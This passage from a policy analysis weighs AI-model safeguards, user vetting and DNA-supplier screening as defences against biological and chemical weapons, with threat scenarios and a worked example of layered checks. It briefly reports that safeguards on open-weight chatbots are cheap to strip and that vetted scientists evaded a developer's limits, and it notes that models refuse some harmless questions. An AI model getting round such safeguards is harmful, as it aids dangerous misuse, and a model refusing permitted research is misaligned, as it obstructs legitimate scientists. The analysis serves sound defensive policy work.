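| Who is covered | Mainly a few large developers of general-purpose models | Laboratories that take federal life sciences money; AI companies vet other users by choice | DNA suppliers that sell to those laboratories or operate in California; chemical firms only for certain substances and activities |
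| What a regulator can observe | Test summaries, incident reports and, if the developer agrees, the model itself | Credentials, employers and stated purposes | Orders, addresses, sales records and the results of test purchases |
| How someone falls outside | Uses an open-weight model or a small specialised one | Works without federal money, or has genuine credentials and hides the purpose | Finds a supplier that does not screen, or already has the material |
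| Who bears the cost | Developers, and scientists whose harmless questions the model refuses | Scientists and their institutions, especially small ones | Suppliers, and customers through prices and delays |
| How fast the rule can change | A developer can adjust a classifier quickly; a statute needs a legislature | A company can change its terms at will; federal policy needs new guidance | A screener can add a sequence quickly; the last federal rewrite came 15 months late |

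Supply chains are the easiest of the three to observe. An official can order a suspicious piece of DNA and see whether the supplier ships it. CAISI can test a model in much the same way when the developer cooperates. Nobody can test a person's intentions, so a regulator of users has to infer them from signs such as an employer or a false address.

Proposals and policies differ on how often officials should revisit the rules, from every six months for Pannu's list of dangerous biological capabilities to every four years for the November policy. Anthropic would have an agency review each year which developers are covered. Four years is a long time in this field, given that OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT in mid-November 2022.

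### Stopping the help at the model

One developer's safeguard can cover millions of users. It can also work at the planning stage. Pannu told Congress that the latest language models answer many biology questions but refuse those about designing a weapon, obtaining materials, testing candidates and releasing the result. A DNA supplier sees only the attempt to obtain materials, when the person may already have a complete plan.

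Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the full text of its June proposal to governments, argues for binding duties on model developers. It would cover companies that build models using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish an opinion on whether the company's account of its risks was right. Fines would grow with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also thinks there should ultimately be some way to block or deter the release of a very dangerous model, but it offers a range of options without choosing one.

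The main objection to these duties is that they miss the software that matters most in biology. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an essay by a researcher who uses such software, argues that the key tools are specialised models built with a fraction of the resources of a leading chatbot, so slowing or safeguarding frontier models would do less against biological threats than against hacking. Anthropic's framework partly concedes this, acknowledging that dangerous models may one day need less computation and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense.

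Open-weight chatbots add a further difficulty. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biology, reports that several chatbots tested had capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

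Neither reply makes duties on developers pointless. People who cannot interpret a specialised model's output will get little use from it, and many careless or impulsive people will use whichever chatbot is already on their phone.

### Checking the person instead of the question

Most people who ask about viruses or toxins have a good reason, and a model that refuses all of them obstructs research. Guerra therefore favours "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". Her approach would define legitimate users precisely and give them access to the most powerful tools and data. She points out that scientists already have this kind of access to human genome data for research, under privacy and security rules.

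Vetting users benefits biologists as well as the public. A developer that knows nothing about its users has to set its safeguards for the most dangerous of them, but once it has vetted a vaccine laboratory, it can answer questions from that laboratory that it would refuse from a stranger. Vetting a small group of applicants also produces fewer false alarms than monitoring everyone.

But credentials do not show what people intend, as Anthropic found with the scientists who evaded its regional limits. It is also unclear who should define a legitimate user. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by WDBO, is uneasy that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". A law could set the criteria instead, which would answer Thickstun's objection but raise the free speech problem.

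### The physical step that every project needs

A biological weapon requires physical material, whichever model a person uses and whether or not anyone has vetted the user. The War on the Rocks essay calls DNA synthesis "the clearest point of intervention" because synthetic DNA is the only required material that points to a particular type of virus. Laboratories worldwide use the necessary cells and enzymes for ordinary medical and industrial work, so an inspector could learn little from orders for them.

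*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily, and a malicious buyer could not tell which providers might let an order through.

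The last condition matters because screening achieves almost nothing if an attacker knows which companies screen poorly. If 80% of companies screen well, an attacker who picks one at random has a four in five chance of meeting a good check. The November policy's public list of certified suppliers works against this condition. University laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but it also shows everyone which suppliers have not been certified, though some of those will screen carefully anyway. A universal law would mostly remove the conflict, because every lawful supplier would have to screen.

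Critics also doubt that screening can keep up with AI design. Teran reports that analysts worry design tools could soon produce working biological agents whose sequences match nothing on a watchlist. This does not seem to have happened yet for whole viruses. In the Stanford work on viruses that infect bacteria, only about 5% of the designs were viable, and the War on the Rocks essay says those were at least 92% identical to a known virus. Screening software would probably detect that similarity. The Microsoft study suggests that the concern is more pressing for single proteins, including many toxins.

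A more basic limitation is that a rule on sales reaches only people who need to buy something.

### Four people and what would stop them

**A novice with a commercial chatbot** faces the most obstacles. The chatbot may refuse, a classifier may block the exchange, and a careful DNA supplier will ask about an institutional affiliation that the novice lacks. RAND (2026), announcing its biosecurity strategy in August, says that losing access to key materials and information may stop a lone person with few resources or skills. Laboratory work is another obstacle, as the 2025 trial showed. The law provides weaker protection than these obstacles suggest. State law requires a large developer to keep its own promises about safeguards, but no federal law stops the novice from trying a supplier that does not screen.

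**A skilled actor with an open-weight model** avoids the first two kinds of check completely. The necessary bench skills are not especially rare. The War on the Rocks essay puts the number of workers who have them in the tens of thousands, and its author grew a live, infectious virus from DNA as a 19-year-old intern. AI is also reducing trial and error. According to the same essay, the share of designed proteins that bind to their chosen target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that once took a large one.

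Supplier screening is then the main control left, and it would be much more useful against an individual than against a government, because a state weapons programme can make its own DNA. RAND considers it easier to discourage such programmes, by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught, than to stop them.

**An insider in a licensed laboratory** has already passed most of the checks that other people face. The FBI has assessed this person, the employer is genuine, and almost any question or order has a plausible explanation. An AI company would probably approve the account, and a DNA supplier would probably fill the order. The insider may not need to order anything, because the laboratory may already hold the agent. The Belfer Center lists insider threats first among the factors that weaken physical barriers to misuse. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory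 sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before prosecutors charged him.

Duties on model developers and DNA suppliers add little when the threat comes from someone who already works in the laboratory. The laboratory itself has to detect the threat, through stock records, rules about working alone, and colleagues who feel able to report a concern. The Select Agent Program is the most relevant existing law, but its background checks cannot predict what someone may decide to do five years later.

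The DNA rules do not cover buyers of chemical precursors. Sellers can learn little from the product itself, and federal law mostly does not require domestic sellers to ask questions. With so few other safeguards, a chatbot's refusal may matter more here than in the biological cases. That makes it harder to justify leaving chemical weapons out of Anthropic's framework. Hardly any of the rules adopted since 2023 would apply to a buyer with a chemistry degree who does not ask an AI for advice.

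### Stacking the checks: a worked example

Most experts want several checks at once. An example with invented figures shows why, and where the argument for them can go wrong. Suppose there are 100 attempts to obtain dangerous DNA with an AI model's help. Model safeguards stop 50% of them, user checks stop 40% of the rest, and supplier screening stops 80% of what remains, so six attempts get through.

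| Situation | Left after model safeguards | Left after user checks | Left after supplier screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks apply | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| The attempts use an open-weight model | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| A supplier that does not screen is available | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Both of the above | 100 | 100 | 100 |

None of the checks is especially good on its own, but together they stop 94 attempts, and getting past them all does not by itself produce a weapon.

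The order of the checks does not affect the total, which is 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6. Halving the share that gets through any one check would reduce the total to 3. On these figures, a government should improve whichever check is cheapest to improve, even if another is weaker.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that each stops the same share of attempts regardless of what happened at earlier checks. This is unlikely, because people who get past a chatbot's safeguards will tend to be more capable and determined, which will also help them get past the supplier. Suppose 80 of the 100 attempts come from amateurs and 20 from professionals.

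| | 80 amateurs | 20 professionals | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that model safeguards would stop | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Share that user checks would stop | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Share that supplier screening would stop | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Attempts that pass all three | 0.8 | 14.4 | 15.2 |

Each check performs just as well as before when tested separately on everyone. But about 15 attempts now pass instead of six, nearly all of them from professionals. A regulator who looked only at each check's average success rate would badly underestimate the danger and be wrong about where it came from.

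Different checks can also fail for the same reason. One set of misleading credentials, for example, might satisfy both an AI company and a DNA supplier. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra lists help with getting around controls on materials as a separate risk from help with making a weapon. A model without safeguards could therefore make supplier screening less effective, so the figure of 20 in the open-weight case may be too low.

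Buyers can also try another supplier after being refused. If three suppliers each have an independent 80% chance of stopping a buyer, the chance that all three do so is about 51%. Of the 30 attempts that reached the suppliers in the first example, about 15 would then succeed instead of six.

But repeated attempts also leave more traces. According to RAND's main findings, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, someone who tries several models, DNA suppliers and vendors produces signals that are ambiguous individually but can form a recognisable pattern together. If an AI company's warning made suppliers examine a customer more closely, the checks would work better together than the simple multiplication predicts. That requires someone to collect the signals, which RAND thinks no single company or agency can do.

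### Proposals that combine the targets

RAND's strategy has nine parts. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access for sensitive ones. One expands screening of products and customers. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs across companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the source and a fast response to outbreaks. The strategy focuses on attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, so it offers little against chemical weapons or small toxin attacks.

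Two studies from Harvard's Belfer Center also combine duties on models with duties on suppliers. The earlier one, on the dual-use frontier, recommends universal DNA screening and government-licensed auditors for frontier models. It also recommends licensing sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before purchase and a record of each later transfer. That would help with second-hand benchtop machines, which the November policy barely covers. The later one, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), proposes federal rules for models and automated laboratories above set levels of both computation and biological capability. The rules would apply even where two systems reach those levels only in combination.

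A third proposal connects the targets more directly. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists checking metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis among its preferred measures. A supplier might then learn something about how a design was made as well as what it resembles. Presumably this would work only for software that keeps accurate logs, and someone running an altered open model would not provide them.

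The plans disagree about what companies should get in return. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would reward independent audits and careful testing with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and "liability safe harbors", which protect a company from some lawsuits. Anthropic argues in its framework that complying with a federal regime should not by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. Anthropic's position is better while the tests remain so uncertain. If passing a weak test protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to fix a danger the test missed.

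Adding checks makes more work for legitimate scientists. A small laboratory might have to prove its legitimacy to an AI company, a DNA supplier, an equipment regulator and a funding agency, often with the same documents. A shared system for verifying scientists would save a lot of this work, but it would also make the checks less independent, because one mistaken approval would be accepted everywhere. A reasonable compromise would be to share proof of identity and employment and let each organisation judge the scientist's purpose.

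RAND also warns that several of its measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. This applies more to measures for open-weight models and DNA suppliers than to those for hospitals and disease monitoring, which protect Americans whatever other countries do.

### Should the next dollar go to vaccines, detection and hospitals?

Some experts think the government should focus less on where to place legal duties and more on surviving an outbreak. *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI*, a 2024 opinion piece in Federal Times, accepted that closing gaps in DNA screening would help but argued that "we can't regulate away all of the risk". It favoured spending the money on early detection. The War on the Rocks essay similarly calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence, because today's AI tools can modify existing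 viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones.

The best argument for this view is that spending on defenses such as vaccine factories helps no matter which model or supplier an attacker used. It also helps if no attack ever happens, because natural outbreaks will still occur. The spending cannot wait because, as Anthropic's framework notes, disease monitoring and stockpiles take years to build and cannot be created during a crisis.

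Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also argue that an enemy would have less reason to expect an attack to succeed if the country could detect an outbreak early, work out who caused it and limit the damage. They recommend a nationwide monitoring system based on wastewater and on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular pathogens. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would pay for it over several years, with emergency money released automatically. They would also turn FELIX, an intelligence research programme that developed ways to recognise engineered organisms, into a permanent service. These measures might well influence a government, but they would probably do less to deter a person who wants to kill at random and does not expect to survive.

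Biological defence may also be unable to keep up with attackers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, describes a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that found biology currently favours the attacker. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that adversaries can now design threats to evade monitoring built for natural diseases and to defeat stockpiled treatments. If so, a defence designed around the last pandemic might fail against an engineered threat.

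That is a strong objection to stockpiling drugs for a short list of known diseases, but a weaker one to general defences. Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens that nobody was specifically looking for. Pannu recommends developing better filters for reusable respirators and disinfecting air and surfaces in buildings, which should work about as well against a designed virus as against a natural one. Since companies tend to underinvest in such defences, public money would probably make more difference there than in drug discovery.

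Rules and resilience also compete little for funding. DNA suppliers and AI developers would pay most of the cost of the rules that bind them, while taxpayers would pay for nearly all of the monitoring and hospital capacity. A screening law would take little from the health budget, since it needs only small amounts of federal money for NIST's work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends both approaches, listing disease surveillance, treatments and tracing alongside model safeguards and better DNA screening.

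The next large sum of public money against pandemics should probably go to detection and response, while Congress makes screening universal at modest public expense. Early warning and vaccines would save few lives in a chemical attack, so money for that threat is better spent on antidotes, decontamination and emergency staff who can reach victims within minutes.
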